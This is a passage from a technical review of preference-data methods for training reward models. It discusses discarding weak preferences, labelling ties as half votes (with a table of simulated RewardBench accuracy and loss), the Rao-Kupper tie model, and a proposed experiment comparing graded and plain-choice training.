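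Each slight preference would then be worth about a third of a strong one, and the 382 discarded answers would be worth about 137 strong preferences. Adding them would increase the information by almost half with suitably lower weights, and by more than a third with equal weights. The repeat rate for slight preferences comes from only 29 answers, so they could be worth almost nothing or almost as much as strong ones. The researchers could have checked by training on all 673 stated preferences, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

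They also tested the model only on strong preferences, so its 72.8% accuracy applies to about a third of the judgements. A user of the model wouldn't know beforehand whether a new pair belongs to that third.

Close comparisons are particularly useful for estimating small reward differences. With 100 votes, a developer can estimate the reward difference to within about 0.4 when 65% of people prefer A, but only to within about 0.9 when 95% do, because a few more or fewer votes for B change the log odds a lot when nearly everyone agrees. If most responses from current models are passable, training a reward model only on clear wins gives it few examples of the differences it will most often have to score.

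A better argument for discarding weak preferences is that raters' shared habits, such as favouring the second response or the longer one, affect close comparisons most. More data won't remove these biases, but a project may be able to keep the close pairs if it randomizes the order of responses and checks whether raters favour longer ones.

### Training on ties

In a second simulation, Liu and colleagues varied how many of the 32,768 training comparisons in each run were ties, which they labeled 0.5. The table shows the loss on held-out comparisons, where predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.69.

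| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, loss | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The RewardBench scores only weakly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a certain proportion of ties improves learning. The best share of ties was 75% for Llama and 25% for Gemma, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The more surprising result is that replacing three quarters of the clear preferences with ties barely reduced accuracy.

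The effect on the loss was much larger. Without ties, both models ranked more than 92% of the held-out pairs correctly, yet had a higher loss than a model that always predicts 50%. They must have been extremely confident about the pairs they got wrong. Replacing a quarter of the comparisons with ties corrected most of this, because training on a tie pushes the two responses' scores together.

The effect would probably be smaller in real data. In the simulation, every label that wasn't a tie favoured the response that the large reward model preferred, so only ties limited the reward differences. With real raters, votes for the other response also limit them. But a project that keeps only strong preferences, or removes comparisons on which raters disagree, makes its data more like the simulated data without ties.

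The experiment also held the number of comparisons constant, but a project that has already collected ties must either use them or train on fewer comparisons. Liu and colleagues expect training on fewer comparisons to give worse results, but don't report testing this.

Their method treats a tie as half a vote for each response. An older alternative, the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, gives ties a probability of their own:

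probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + λ × e^(−d))

The constant λ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. The model is the same as ordinal regression with three answers and thresholds at −ln λ and ln λ. Liu and colleagues consider it needlessly complicated because someone has to choose λ, and a longer scale needs more such constants. That objection is weaker now that *Beyond Binary Preferences* has shown how to learn the thresholds during training, although the penalty on them still needs tuning.

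Neither method shows whether raters are all indifferent between two responses or evenly split over them. A developer who wants to give different users different responses still needs separate answers from several raters.

### Evidence from trained language models

Better reward models don't always produce better language models, so the value of graded answers depends on how well the language model performs after the last stage of training. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model itself, but their experiments cover only reward models. Li and colleagues tested their autoraters as judges but didn't use them to train another model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* calls such training an important next step.

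Two studies from earlier sections reached this stage, but neither isolates the value of graded answers. Huang and colleagues reduced every graded answer to A, B or a tie before training, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues estimated their soft labels from plain choices. Both improved their language models, which suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without asking raters how strong their preferences are.

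A direct test would train three language models from one set of graded comparisons: one on the grades, one on the same answers reduced to plain choices, and one on smoothed plain choices. A fourth model would be trained on plain choices from a somewhat larger set of pairs, since raters can judge more pairs in the same time if they don't give grades. Training should move all the models equally far from the original model, because a change in the scale of the rewards alone can alter that distance. New raters would then compare the models' responses. Researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because single runs can differ by more than the gain the test is meant to detect.
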